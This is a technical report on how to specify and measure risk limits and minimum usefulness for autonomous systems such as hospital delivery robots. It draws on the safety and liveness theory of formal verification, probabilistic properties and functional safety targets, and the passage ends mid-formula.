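# Safety Boundaries and Minimum Usefulness in Autonomous Systems: Measuring Risk and Utility Over Time Under Disruption

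## Risk, usefulness and disruption: the problem stated

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions over time without step-by-step human control. People who build or regulate such systems usually require them to keep the risk they create below some maximum and to deliver at least some minimum of useful service. Either requirement alone is often easy to meet. For example, a delivery robot that never leaves its charger will not hit anyone, but it also delivers nothing. It is harder to meet both at once, and to keep meeting both after a part fails, an attacker interferes or the surroundings change. Robotaxis, aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and software agents all pose some version of this problem. Researchers in formal verification, safety engineering, control theory and decision theory have worked on parts of it, often under different names.

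### A robot in a narrow corridor

Potaro is a robot that carries medicines, specimens and other supplies around Toyota Memorial Hospital in Toyota City, Japan. Twenty-four of them have worked there since May 2023, and Toyota's *Coexistence With the In-Hospital Transport Robot Potaro* reports a transport success rate of 99% and a total distance of 27,000 km as of January 2026. With their earlier navigation software, the robots slowed down and stopped when their sensors detected a person or an obstacle on the path, and worked out a new route if the stop lasted long enough. Takumi Sakamoto, one of the developers, calls this approach "very safe". It also relied on other people stepping aside. Hospital staff did, but patients did not know how the robot would move, and in busy areas it stood still for long periods or repeatedly recalculated its route.

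A standing robot is a bigger nuisance in the hospital's narrow corridors. A robot and a bed need about 2.3 metres to pass comfortably, and Toyota's *Robots Carrying Medicine in Place of Humans!* shows a corridor of about 2.1 metres where a robot in transit blocked a bed. Reversing out was unattractive because the corridor could be more than 30 metres long, the medicines had a delivery deadline, and backtracking would have complicated the fleet's routing software. Toyota's engineers instead put 242 cameras on the ceilings. Before a robot enters a narrow stretch, it queries a server, which checks the camera images for beds and carts and instructs it to enter or wait.

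Suppose one of these robots is halfway down the corridor, with a bed coming the other way, when its main sensor fails. (Toyota reports no such incident.) The robot could stop, which rules out driving into anyone but leaves the patient in the bed stuck. It could also move forward slowly using its remaining working sensors, back out over floor that was clear a minute ago, or call a nurse and wait. The right choice depends on how much harm each option could do, how likely that harm is, and how badly the ward needs the medicine.

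### What the words mean

Definitions of autonomy differ mainly in emphasis. ISO's *Robotics* (2021), the field's international vocabulary, defines it as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the robot's current state and sensor readings, without human intervention. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, add that the system should do this for prolonged periods and adapt to internal and external changes. Their examples are self-driving cars, drones, underwater vehicles and service robots.

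In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) divide an autonomous system's behaviour into a repeating cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. For instance, a barometer senses air pressure, and software turns the pressure into an estimate of altitude. The system uses that estimate to choose an action and carries it out, which changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. A dead sensor disrupts the first step, so the robot's model of the corridor goes stale and every later decision relies on it. McDermid and colleagues therefore want autonomous systems to monitor their own health and change their mode of operation when a sensor fails, but this doesn't determine which mode they should change to.

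The sensor failure is a disruption, meaning a fault, attack or change in the surroundings that pushes a system out of normal operation. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems*, the web page of a 2024 research seminar, lists "uncertainty, change, faults, failure, adversity" and includes unforeseen disruptions as well as those designers anticipated. An unexpected bed is a disruption, and jamming the robot's link to the camera server would be another.

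The usual reference for terms such as "harm" and "hazard" is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies for people who write safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A robot that is carrying something presents several hazards at once. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), a paper on household robots, distinguishes between the robot's body, the object it holds and whatever is inside that object. A robot with a bowl of hot soup can hurt someone by bumping into them, dropping the bowl or spilling the soup. McDermid and his colleagues point out that the same humanoid robot also presents different hazards in a retirement home than in a factory.

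Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under the guide's definition, the probability covers people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance of then avoiding or limiting the harm. That chance varies between people, because a visitor can jump out of the way of a robot that a patient in bed cannot avoid.

A risk figure also needs a period of time. The Potaro fleet makes 170 transports on an average day, or about 62,000 a year. If one transport in 100,000 bruised a bystander (an invented rate), the risk of any single trip would look negligible, but the hospital should expect a bruise about every 19 months.

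Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, judged by the current values of society. Under this definition, no product is free of all risk. People therefore set the maximum allowed risk, and may later revise it. The guide also tells standards writers to take care that a measure against one risk does not produce another intolerable one, a warning that applies to the robot blocking the bed.

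The guide gives much less space to usefulness. None of its sixteen defined terms covers it, and suitability for purpose appears only as one factor in deciding how much risk to tolerate. This report uses the term "utility" for usefulness, meaning the amount of useful service a system delivers, measured on a scale that its users or designers set for the application. For a hospital robot, the scale might be patients served per hour or the share of deliveries that arrive on time. Toyota's 99% is a utility figure and doesn't measure how often the robots hurt or obstructed anyone.

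A system can fail simply because it is not useful enough. Moxi, a one-armed delivery robot from Diligent Robotics, arrived at Good Samaritan Hospital near Seattle in the summer of 2023. Nurses there told Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* that it got lost between floors and struggled with the lifts. They did not trust it to get blood samples to the laboratory while they were still usable, and eventually a person had to walk along with it. The hospital gave the robot up in July 2024. A sister hospital followed in August 2025, and its management wrote to staff that "utilization of the robots was not extensive". This account relies on a few nurses, and the robot had arrived during contract negotiations over workload. Diligent counts more than 1.3 million completed tasks across its customers. But the two hospitals dropped Moxi without anyone needing to show that it was dangerous. Its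 usefulness had fallen below the minimum that made it worth keeping, which can be called the utility floor.

### The problem as the Dagstuhl group put it

Seminar 24182 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, ran from 28 April to 3 May 2024 and dealt with autonomous systems that withstand disruption. *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* (Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, 2024) contains the summaries that the seminar's working groups wrote. The safety group, seven participants from five universities and the engineering company Bosch, looked at a system's risk and utility over time. The system counts as unsafe when its risk exceeds a specified maximum, called the safety boundary, and as no longer useful when its utility falls below a required minimum.

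The group wrote no formulas, but its statement translates easily. Let $R(t)$ stand for the risk at time $t$ and $U(t)$ for the utility. The requirement is then

$$R(t) \le R_{\max} \quad \text{and} \quad U(t) \ge U_{\min} \quad \text{at every time } t,$$

and the interesting stretch of time is the one that follows a disruption. The group's own label for the condition on utility is "liveness", a word that has a different and more exact meaning in formal verification.

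The group then sketched three ways a system might respond. In the baseline case, the system stays inside the safety boundary but its utility drops to zero. The corridor robot that stops and waits for a technician behaves like this, provided that nobody is harmed because the passage is blocked. The group calls even this system resilient, which is generous, since the seminar's announcement had defined resilient systems as ones that continue to provide the required functionality.

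For this baseline, the group noted that once utility reaches zero, risk may also fall to zero or may stay at its original level. The outcome depends on the application, because doing nothing is safe only in some settings.

The corridor also suggests that stopping can increase risk, a possibility the group did not list. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot in a hospital corridor with two or three stretchers approaching at 3.0 metres per second. The stretchers filled the usable width and the robot's top speed was 2.85 metres per second, so it could not avoid them by stopping or outrunning them, but it could escape into a side room. A controller that could choose among many manoeuvres, including entering nearby rooms, brought the robot to its goal in 86 of 100 test cases. The best of four controllers whose only fallback was to retreat the way the robot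 had come succeeded in 14. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal within 180 seconds, without a collision and without the controller running out of permissible commands, so the score measures safety and usefulness together. The controller with many manoeuvres failed on safety or feasibility in 12 runs and ran out of time in the other 2. The simulated stretchers never brake, whereas real porters would presumably shout or slow down.

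The group's next pattern, "enhanced resilience", describes a system that stays inside the safety boundary and keeps its utility at the desired level. It absorbs repeated shocks and recovers from each one, but does not get better at doing so. Risk and utility move in opposite directions, so the system is less useful when it is riskier. Improving safety therefore need not reduce performance. For example, a robot with a failing sensor is often both slower and more dangerous than a healthy one, and repairing the sensor improves both speed and safety.

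The safety group wrote of utility at the "desired level", but the executive summary of the same report refers to a "minimal level of utility", which is a different requirement. A robot that still delivers urgent medicines after a fault, but leaves the linen until the next day, might meet the minimum but fall far short of the desired level.

The remaining pattern is that of the antifragile system, which improves its own resilience through the disruptions it meets. Over repeated shocks it lowers its risk and raises its utility, gradually and with occasional setbacks. The group imagined a controller that can modify and extend the set of operating states in which the system is safe. To count as antifragile, a system must make these improvements itself, while running. Potaro's record in narrow corridors improved after beds got stuck, and a chart of it might look much like the group's description,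 but the robots don't meet the definition because engineers with ladders and cameras made the improvement.

### How much weight the statement can bear

The safety group's contribution is brief even for a workshop, taking up fewer than 400 words of a report by Burton and colleagues that is listed at 22 pages. Schloss Dagstuhl's schedule gave the break-out groups sessions of one to two hours. The text contains no data, worked system or proof. The group said a proper treatment would need a formalisation that captures both the safety and the utility of a system, using measurable properties that represent the requirements of the particular application, but it did not supply one. It ended with open questions, including how to maintain safety after a resilient or antifragile system has changed. The text is best read as a careful problem statement by people who know the area, and it does not establish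 whether any given system meets the two requirements.

Later work has tended to address one half of the problem. *RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025), co-written by Marc Carwehl of the safety group, presents a software tool that takes a system's performance over time and computes measures such as how long performance stayed below a threshold. The tool has no separate measure of risk. In the demonstration, on programs that identify gases in a pipeline, performance is classification accuracy, so a mistake that could hurt somebody lowers it as much as a harmless one.

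*Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (Vogel and Langendörfer, 2026) models risk after a disruption as a peak $r_0$ that decays at a rate $\lambda$, so that $r(t) = r_0 e^{-\lambda t}$. Adding this up over all future time gives a total exposure of $r_0/\lambda$. A peak of 0.8 that decays at 0.4 per minute and a peak of 0.2 that decays at 0.1 per minute both give a total of 2, but only the first exceeds a safety boundary of 0.5, so total exposure cannot substitute for maximum risk. The model also leaves out utility. In the paper's illustration, a battery-powered system gets a better risk curve by switching off its non-critical parts, and the score does not include the service lost with them.

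The vocabulary has not settled either. Schloss Dagstuhl scheduled another seminar, *Resilient AI-Driven Software Systems*, for September 2026, and its organisers still listed a unified definition of resilience among the outcomes they hoped for.

Engineers still have to work out how to state the safety boundary and the minimum level of usefulness precisely enough for a test or a proof to show whether a system respects them. They also have to work out how to measure risk and utility over the course of a disruption, when stopping protects people and when it endangers them, and what a system should do if no available action satisfies both limits.

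## Safety and liveness as properties of behaviour over time

Testing or proving that a robot respects a limit requires stating the limit so that the robot's behaviour either satisfies or violates it. Since Leslie Lamport's 1977 paper on proving the correctness of programs whose parts run at the same time, computer scientists have sorted such statements into two classes. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. If two programs share a printer, "they never print at the same time" is a safety property, and "a program that asks for the printer eventually gets it" is a liveness property.

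The terms "safety" and "liveness" can mislead people from other fields, because neither refers to harm or benefit. "The robot never plays music" is a safety property, and "the robot eventually hits somebody" is a liveness property. Watching the robot for a limited time can show that it has broken a safety property, but never that it has broken a liveness property.

### Definitions through finite prefixes

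In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness precise. They model a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$, often called a trace. If the system halts, its final state repeats forever, so a robot that parks permanently still has an infinite trace. A property is the set of traces that meet a requirement. A prefix is a finite initial part of a trace, and observers only ever see a prefix. In the robot examples below, successive states are one minute apart.

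A property $P$ is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a prefix that no continuation can repair. Writing $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of $\sigma$, and $\beta$ for an infinite continuation,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } i \text{ such that } \sigma_i\beta \notin P \text{ for every } \beta.$$

The bad thing can be almost anything, provided it happens at an identifiable point and nothing later can undo it. If the robot hits a trolley at 14:03, the full trace contains a collision however well the robot drives afterwards.

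A property $P$ is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states $\alpha$ has at least one continuation that satisfies it:

$$\text{for every } \alpha \text{ there is a } \beta \text{ such that } \alpha\beta \in P.$$

The robot may still make a delivery, however long it has gone without one. The good thing need not happen at a single moment. For example, "the program makes progress infinitely often" is a liveness property, although no single step fulfils it.

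Alpern and Schneider defend this definition by considering a proposed liveness property that does not meet it. Some finite stretch of behaviour would then have no acceptable continuation, and that stretch would itself be a bad thing that the property forbids. The property would therefore be at least partly a safety property. They concede that nobody can prove such a definition correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts.

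In both definitions, a continuation can be any sequence of states, including one that the actual machine could never produce. Lamport (2025) notes in a footnote in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that someone who knows the program can often tell much sooner that the good thing will not happen. For example, if the robot's axle has snapped and nobody will repair it, its engineers know that it will not deliver. "The robot eventually delivers" is still a liveness property, because the classification applies to the requirement and not to the robot.

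Requirements of this kind are usually written in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" ($\Box$) and "eventually" ($\Diamond$). $\Box A$ holds if $A$ is true now and at every later state. $\Diamond A$ holds if $A$ is true now or at some later state. The symbols can be combined, so $\Box\Diamond A$ means that $A$ is true infinitely often, and $\Diamond\Box A$ means that $A$ is always true from some point on.

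### Splitting a requirement into two parts

The requirement that the robot delivers without ever colliding, or $\Box\neg\textit{collision} \wedge \Diamond\textit{delivery}$, where $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and", is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It is not a safety property because a robot that sits in its charger forever violates it, yet every prefix of that behaviour could still be followed by a delivery without a collision. It is not a liveness property because a prefix that contains a collision has no acceptable continuation.

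Mixed requirements like this one are common. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a trace satisfies the original property exactly when it satisfies both parts. Their proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets, an idea they credit to the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin. The same argument also works directly with prefixes.

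For any property $P$, let $\bar P$ be the set of traces whose every prefix has some continuation in $P$. This set contains $P$. It is also a safety property, because any trace outside $\bar P$ has a prefix with no continuation in $P$, so every trace with that prefix is also outside $\bar P$. Let $L$ contain all the traces that are in $P$ or outside $\bar P$. A trace in both $\bar P$ and $L$ must belong to $P$, so $\bar P \cap L = P$.

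Finally, we show that $L$ is a liveness property, meaning that every finite sequence $\alpha$ has a continuation in $L$. If $\alpha$ has a continuation in $P$, that trace is also in $L$. If it has none, every trace that begins with $\alpha$ lies outside $\bar P$ and is therefore in $L$.

For the delivery robot, any collision-free prefix can continue with a delivery and no collisions, so $\bar P$ is $\Box\neg\textit{collision}$. The liveness part given by the construction is that the robot eventually delivers or eventually collides. This is the weakest requirement that, combined with "never collides", gives back the original property. Engineers would write the more natural "eventually delivers", which also gives back the original when combined with "never collides".

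If the requirement counts only collisions on the way to the delivery, a robot that delivers its medicines and then hits a trolley on the way home would meet the requirement. Temporal logic calls this kind of requirement an "until" property. Alpern and Schneider split properties of this form into a safety part, here "no collision before the delivery", and a liveness part, "the delivery eventually happens".

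A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies either version of the safety part. Lamport notes that a program that does nothing likewise satisfies most safety properties, and gives this as a reason to check liveness as well. A mistake in the mathematical description of a program may rule out every error the program could make, along with most of what it should do. A check of the safety properties alone would then pass despite the mistake.

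Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties, as long as the system has more than one possible state. Suppose the robot can park in bay A or bay B. The requirement "the robot never collides, or it ends up parked in bay A forever" is a liveness property, because any history, even one with a collision, can continue with the robot parked in bay A forever. The matching requirement for bay B is also a liveness property. The robot can't end up parked forever in both bays, so if it satisfies both requirements, it never collides. Nobody would write a specification this way, but the example shows that a list of liveness properties can imply a strict prohibition without stating it.

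It also shows that two liveness properties can contradict each other. "Ends up in bay A forever" and "ends up in bay B forever" are each achievable after any history, but not together. Plotkin disliked the definition for this reason. By contrast, the intersection of two safety properties is always a safety property.

### Four readings of the utility floor

The Dagstuhl safety group called its condition on utility "liveness". Whether the condition is a liveness property in the strict sense depends on what it means for a system to "stay useful". The phrase could mean at least four different requirements, some of which are safety properties and others liveness properties. As before, $U$ is utility and $U_{\min}$ is the utility floor.

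| Reading | In symbols | Class | When an observer can be sure of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility never drops below the floor | $\Box\,(U \ge U_{\min})$ | Safety | At the first low minute |
| Utility always eventually returns to the floor | $\Box\Diamond\,(U \ge U_{\min})$ | Liveness | Never |
| Utility returns within $T$ minutes of any drop | $\Box\Diamond_{\le T}\,(U \ge U_{\min})$ | Safety | $T$ minutes after a drop without recovery |
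| Long-run average utility is at least the floor | $\liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t<n} U(t) \ge U_{\min}$ | Liveness | Never |

**Never below.** A trace that violates this requirement has a first minute in which utility is too low. No continuation after that minute can satisfy the requirement, so it is a safety property. The group's wording suggests this reading, and the safety boundary has the same form. Read literally, the group's problem therefore combines two safety properties and contains no liveness property. Lamport's remark about idle programs applies to most safety properties, but not to a utility floor, which a robot violates immediately if it does nothing.

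**Always returns** is a liveness property, meaning that any finite record of the robot's utility can be extended to a complete trace that satisfies it. However low its utility has been, the robot could recover in the next minute and stay above the floor forever.

This reading guarantees very little. Suppose the robot's first outage lasts one minute, the next two, the next four, and so on, with an hour of normal operation between outages. The robot satisfies "always eventually returns", although its 21st outage lasts about two years. *From Liveness to Promptness* describes the missing limit as troubling, because designers who write "eventually" tend to have a bounded wait in mind, even if they don't know the bound. The paper adds a "prompt" version of "eventually" to temporal logic, which requires the wait to have some bound. Requiring outages to stay within some unspecified limit is still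 a liveness property of the trace, because after any finite series of outages the robot could work without interruption, and its longest outage so far would serve as the limit. An observer can detect a violation only if the limit is a specific number.

**Back within $T$ minutes.** Suppose $T$ is 10 and utility drops below the floor at 14:00. If utility stays below the floor through 14:10, the robot has violated the requirement, and nothing it does later can change that. Every violation becomes irreversible at a definite time in this way, so adding the deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property.

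This argument assumes that time keeps advancing. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) observes that a response within a set time "has many characteristics of safety" and traces this to the implicit "liveliness" of time. If a model let a system take infinitely many steps between 14:00 and 14:10, some traces would never reach the deadline. The robot would never recover on such a trace, yet no finite prefix would prove a violation. This cannot happen when states are one minute apart.

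A known end to the robot's service has a similar effect. If the hospital will scrap the robot on 31 December, "eventually" means "by 31 December", and anyone can check on that date whether the property held.

The formula for the **long-run average** uses the limit inferior, the lowest level that the running average of utility keeps approaching, because the running average may never settle. No finite stretch of behaviour affects this limit. Suppose the floor is 8 deliveries an hour, and the robot is out of action for its first 30 days and then makes 10 deliveries an hour around the clock. After 120 days of work its average reaches 8, and it then climbs towards 10. The same calculation works for an outage of any finite length, so every prefix has an acceptable continuation, which makes the long-run floor a liveness property.

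The requirement cannot also be a safety property. Alpern and Schneider point out that the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one that every trace satisfies, and a robot that never delivers anything violates this requirement. It would become a safety property if the average had to be at least 8 over every period of 30 consecutive days, because an observer could then identify the day on which a 30-day average fell below 8.

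### What a monitor can catch

A monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports when the system has broken a requirement. For "never below", the monitor compares each utility reading with the floor. For "back within 10 minutes", it also needs a counter that starts when utility drops and resets when utility recovers. In both cases, the monitor can raise the alarm at a definite moment, and the alarm is certain to be correct if the readings are.

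No monitor can detect a violation of "always eventually returns", even with perfect readings and unlimited memory. If the robot has stood still for three weeks, the monitor can only report that it has not come back yet. Nor can it confirm that the requirement is met, because any recovery might be the last. "The robot eventually delivers" is slightly easier to monitor, since the first delivery confirms it, but the monitor can never report a violation. Anybody who wants an alarm for lost usefulness must therefore choose a deadline or an averaging period, and justify the choice. A deadline that is too short produces alarms about robots that were about to recover, and one that is too long delays the alarm while the ward waits for deliveries.

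Lamport says that liveness is useless in theory, since nobody lives forever, but useful in practice. Proving that a program finishes eventually is often easier than proving that it finishes within a given time, and it is still worth doing because a program that never finishes certainly doesn't finish soon enough. Working out why it must finish also helps an engineer judge how long it will take. These benefits come from analysing a description of the system before it runs, when a proof or an exhaustive search can cover everything the system might do, whereas the monitor can use only what has already happened.

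Safety properties also have a drawback after a disruption. If a robot's utility falls below the floor for even one minute, the robot has permanently violated the "never below" property. A yes-or-no verdict therefore does not distinguish a robot that recovered after one minute from one that stopped working permanently in the corridor.

### From yes or no to numbers

*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends the theory to properties that give every trace a value, such as a response time or an average output. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) is a longer treatment that develops the theory further and adds algorithms for finite-state models.

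Both works explain the idea with a "ghost monitor". This imaginary device watches a trace and keeps track of every final value that is still possible. Somebody proposes a hypothesis of the form "the value of this trace is at least $v$", and the ghost monitor rejects it once no possible continuation could reach $v$. A quantitative property $\Phi$ is safe if the monitor eventually rejects every wrong hypothesis of this form. When the values are ordinary numbers, that amounts to

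$$\Phi(\sigma) < v \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some prefix } \alpha \text{ of } \sigma \text{ has } \sup_{\beta}\, \Phi(\alpha\beta) < v,$$

where the supremum, $\sup$, is the least upper bound of the values that continuations of $\alpha$ can still achieve. A property is live if every trace that falls short of the best possible value has some wrong hypothesis that the monitor can never reject. If the only values are 0 for "violated" and 1 for "satisfied", the definitions reduce to those of Alpern and Schneider.

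The running example in both works is a system that receives requests and grants them while a clock ticks. Suppose it grants its first request after 4 ticks, the second after 7 and the third after 3. The *shortest* response time is a safe property. The hypothesis that it is at least 5 ticks becomes false as soon as the system grants the first request, and no later response can make it true.

The *longest* response time behaves in the opposite way, because later events can increase it but never reduce it. The monitor can reject wrong hypotheses of the form "at most $v$", and Henzinger and colleagues call such properties co-safe. The hypothesis "at most 6" fails at the seventh tick of the second wait. Most customers prefer shorter times, and reversing the order of the values to reflect this makes the longest response time a safe property. It is then the numerical counterpart of "back within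 $T$ minutes" and covers every $T$ at once.

The ghost monitor can never reject a hypothesis that the *average* response time over the whole trace is "at least $v$" or "at most $v$". Whatever the monitor has observed so far, the average falls to 0 if the system grants every later request immediately, and grows without limit if the next request waits forever. Boker and colleagues prove that the same holds for every property whose value is unaffected by adding or removing a finite stretch at the beginning of the trace. They call such properties both live and co-live, and long-run average utility is one of them.

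The lowest utility a robot reaches, by contrast, is a safe property. It can give different scores to the robot that dipped for a minute and the one that died, because the dip may have been shallow. Boker and colleagues show that a property is safe exactly when it can be computed by scoring every prefix and taking the greatest lower bound of the scores. The depth of a drop has this form, but it does not show how quickly the robot recovered, so recovery time needs its own measures.

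Alpern and Schneider's decomposition survives the move to numbers. For every property $\Phi$ there is a live property $\Psi$ such that, for every trace,

$$\Phi(\sigma) = \min\bigl(\bar\Phi(\sigma),\, \Psi(\sigma)\bigr).$$

Here $\bar\Phi$ is the numerical version of $\bar P$. After each prefix of a trace $\sigma$, there is a best value that is still achievable. This ceiling can only stay the same or fall as the trace goes on, and $\bar\Phi(\sigma)$ is its limit. The companion $\Psi$ equals $\Phi$ wherever $\Phi$ is below $\bar\Phi$, and takes the top value wherever $\Phi$ and $\bar\Phi$ are equal.

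Boker and colleagues illustrate this with a property that equals the average response time if no response ever takes longer than $n$ ticks, and 0 otherwise. Let $n$ be 10. A trace with an average of 4 and a longest response of 9 gets 10 for the safety part and 4 for the liveness part, and the smaller number, 4, is its value. A trace with a single response of 12 ticks gets 0 for the safety part and 10 for the liveness part, so its value is 0. The safety part checks the limit, and the liveness part keeps track of the average for as long as the limit holds. (The score goes up as responses get slower, which makes it a poor target for a real service.)

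The same method works for a robot with a safety boundary. If utility is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, each trace's score is its long-run average utility if risk never exceeded the boundary, and 0 otherwise. The safety part of this score is 1 until the robot crosses the boundary and 0 from then on, so a monitor can compute it minute by minute. The liveness part is the long-run average, which the monitor can never determine. This score gives the boundary absolute priority, since no amount of useful work makes up for one crossing.

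The separation is also practical to compute for models with finitely many states. Boker and colleagues describe a device that draws different amounts of power in different modes and may fail, and ask for its highest long-run power consumption. Their method finds the safety part by computing the best value still reachable from each state of the model. The liveness part gives the consumption as if the device never failed. This computation takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a given model is safe or live can take far more computation, especially when its value is a long-run average.

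For some properties, the ghost monitor can approach the true value from both above and below. Boker and colleagues show that these are the discounting properties, in which later events count for less and less. Suppose each minute's utility lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 0.9 times as much as the minute before. The total can then never exceed 10, and after 44 minutes the remaining minutes can add less than 0.1. A monitor can therefore report the total to within 0.1 in under an hour, but an outage on the second day has practically no effect on the score. Discounting suits a system whose early performance matters most, but it would be a poor way to judge a hospital robot that should work for years.

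### When the behaviour is random

All of these definitions classify single traces, but risk involves probabilities. A requirement such as "the chance of a collision is at most 1%" describes all possible traces together, so no single trace satisfies or violates it. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) therefore replaces the trace with an infinite tree. The root is the system's starting state, and each branch is a possible next step labelled with its probability. A prefix is the top of the tree, cut off at some finite depth.

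The definitions carry over almost word for word. A property is a safety property if every violation appears within some finite depth of the tree, so that no extension beyond that depth can repair it. A property is a liveness property if every tree cut off at a finite depth can be extended to satisfy it. Katoen and colleagues prove that every property of such trees is again the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

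"The robot collides with probability at most 0.5" is a safety property. If the true probability is higher, the probability of a collision within some finite number of steps already exceeds 0.5. "The robot eventually delivers with probability at least 0.5" is a liveness property, because every branch that has not yet reached a delivery could still lead to one.

Changing "at most 0.5" to "less than 0.5" has a surprising effect. Katoen and colleagues give an example that one can retell with a robot. In each round the robot collides with probability 0.4, parks safely for good with probability 0.4, and otherwise tries again. Its total probability of colliding is

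$$0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.2^2 \times 0.4 + \ldots = \frac{0.4}{1 - 0.2} = 0.5.$$

The robot violates the limit "less than 0.5". After any finite number of rounds, though, the sum is still below 0.5 and the robot could in principle stop taking chances, so no finite initial part of the tree proves the violation. The strict version is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. An engineer would hardly care whether the limit is 0.5 or just under it, but a risk limit stated as "at most" is easier to check.

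The requirement closest to the delivery robot's task is that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot delivers and has no collision on the way. This is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It is not liveness because, if the robot collides on its first step with probability 0.02, nothing it does later can meet the requirement. It is not safety because a robot that waits forever violates the requirement, but no finite part of its behaviour shows this. Under a rule from Katoen and colleagues, the safety part of the requirement is that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot either delivers without a prior collision or goes on forever without one. A robot that stays in its charger fully satisfies this part, as it did in the version without probabilities.

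Finite evidence of a violation is also harder to obtain for probabilistic safety properties than for properties of single traces. Katoen and colleagues prove that such violations always have finite counterexamples, but each counterexample is a set of possible runs whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. If a hospital observes a single run in which its robot collides, that run alone does not show whether the probability of a collision was 0.5% or 5%. Checking the limit requires either a model that supplies the probabilities or enough runs under similar conditions to estimate them.

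## The safety boundary: keeping risk below a threshold

The Dagstuhl safety group's condition, $R(t) \le R_{\max}$ at every time $t$, leaves risk "at time $t$" undefined because it does not give the period over which risk is measured. Engineers use at least four different quantities for risk, and a system can stay within a limit on one while exceeding a limit on another.

### Four meanings of "risk at time t"

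Suppose a hospital robot's brakes fail while it is rolling at 1 metre per second towards a bed 10 metres away.

The *hazard rate*, $h(t)$, is the chance of harm per unit time at time $t$, given that no harm has happened yet. The chance of harm in the next short interval $\Delta t$ is then about $h(t)\,\Delta t$. The robot needs ten seconds to reach the bed, so its hazard rate stays near zero until just before the collision, and an alarm based only on the hazard rate would come too late.

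The *chance of harm within a fixed horizon* measures risk over a set period ahead. The robot will almost certainly hit the bed within 30 seconds, so a 30-second horizon shows the danger immediately, while a 5-second horizon shows it only when the robot is 5 metres from the bed. The horizon should be at least as long as the time the robot, or the people near it, need to respond.

The *cumulative chance of harm over a mission* is the chance that harm occurs at any point in the mission, which may be one delivery or a whole service life. It can only grow as the mission goes on, so a limit on it works like a budget that the system uses up.

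*Membership of a set of dangerous states* replaces the probability with a yes-or-no classification. For example, designers might classify any robot with failed brakes as being in a dangerous state, wherever the bed is.

A formula links the hazard rate to the horizon and mission figures. Divide a period into short steps. The chance of getting through one step without harm is about $1 - h(t)\,\Delta t$. Multiplying these chances together, and letting the steps shrink, gives the chance of getting through the whole period. The chance of harm between times $a$ and $b$ is therefore

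$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_a^b h(t)\,dt\right).$$

When the integral is small, $P$ is almost equal to it.

Suppose a robot must keep its hazard rate at or below 0.00001 per hour. If it works at that limit for 10,000 hours, its hazard rate integrates to 0.1, and the chance of harm is $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5%, even though the robot never exceeded its cap. A hospital that wanted to keep the chance below 1% over the same period would need a cap about ten times lower. A robot that ran forever at any constant hazard rate above zero would eventually hurt somebody, so a cumulative limit makes sense only for a mission that ends or a hazard rate that keeps falling.

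Two systems can rank in opposite orders depending on whether risk is measured per hour or per trip. Suppose one car makes a 60 km trip at 60 km/h with a hazard rate of 2 per million hours. The trip takes one hour and carries a risk of 2 in a million. Another car makes the same trip at 20 km/h with a hazard rate of 1 per million hours, so it takes three hours and runs a risk of 3 in a million. The slower car is safer per hour but riskier per trip. A cap of 1.5 per million hours would rule out only the fast car, while a cap of 2.5 in a million per trip would rule out only the slow one.

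Software can often check directly whether a state belongs to a dangerous set, but no sensor measures a hazard rate. *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes a program that checks every 100 milliseconds whether another car is cutting in dangerously. It labels the situation safe or unsafe by comparing it with a critical time to collision. A car just above the critical value gets the same label as one far above it. The label is also useful only if harm is rare in the states that count as safe.

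### Where the limit comes from

Functional safety standards deal with equipment whose malfunction could hurt people, and many of them limit how often a safety function may fail. IEC 61508, the general international standard, has four levels. A safety function that works continuously must fail less than once per 100,000 hours at the lowest and less than once per 100 million hours at the highest.

Equipment that acts only in emergencies needs a different kind of target. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the example of the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, which was allowed to fail at most once per 1,000 demands. Its example for aircraft flight control, which works all the time, is a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The two figures can't be compared directly because they have different units. If the reactor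 needed its protection system once a year, one failure per 1,000 demands would amount to about $10^{-7}$ failures per hour.

Many failures hurt nobody. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) therefore starts with a budget for injuries and works back to the car's behaviour. For a given traffic scenario, the injury rate is roughly

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \times p_b \times p_c \times p_i,$$

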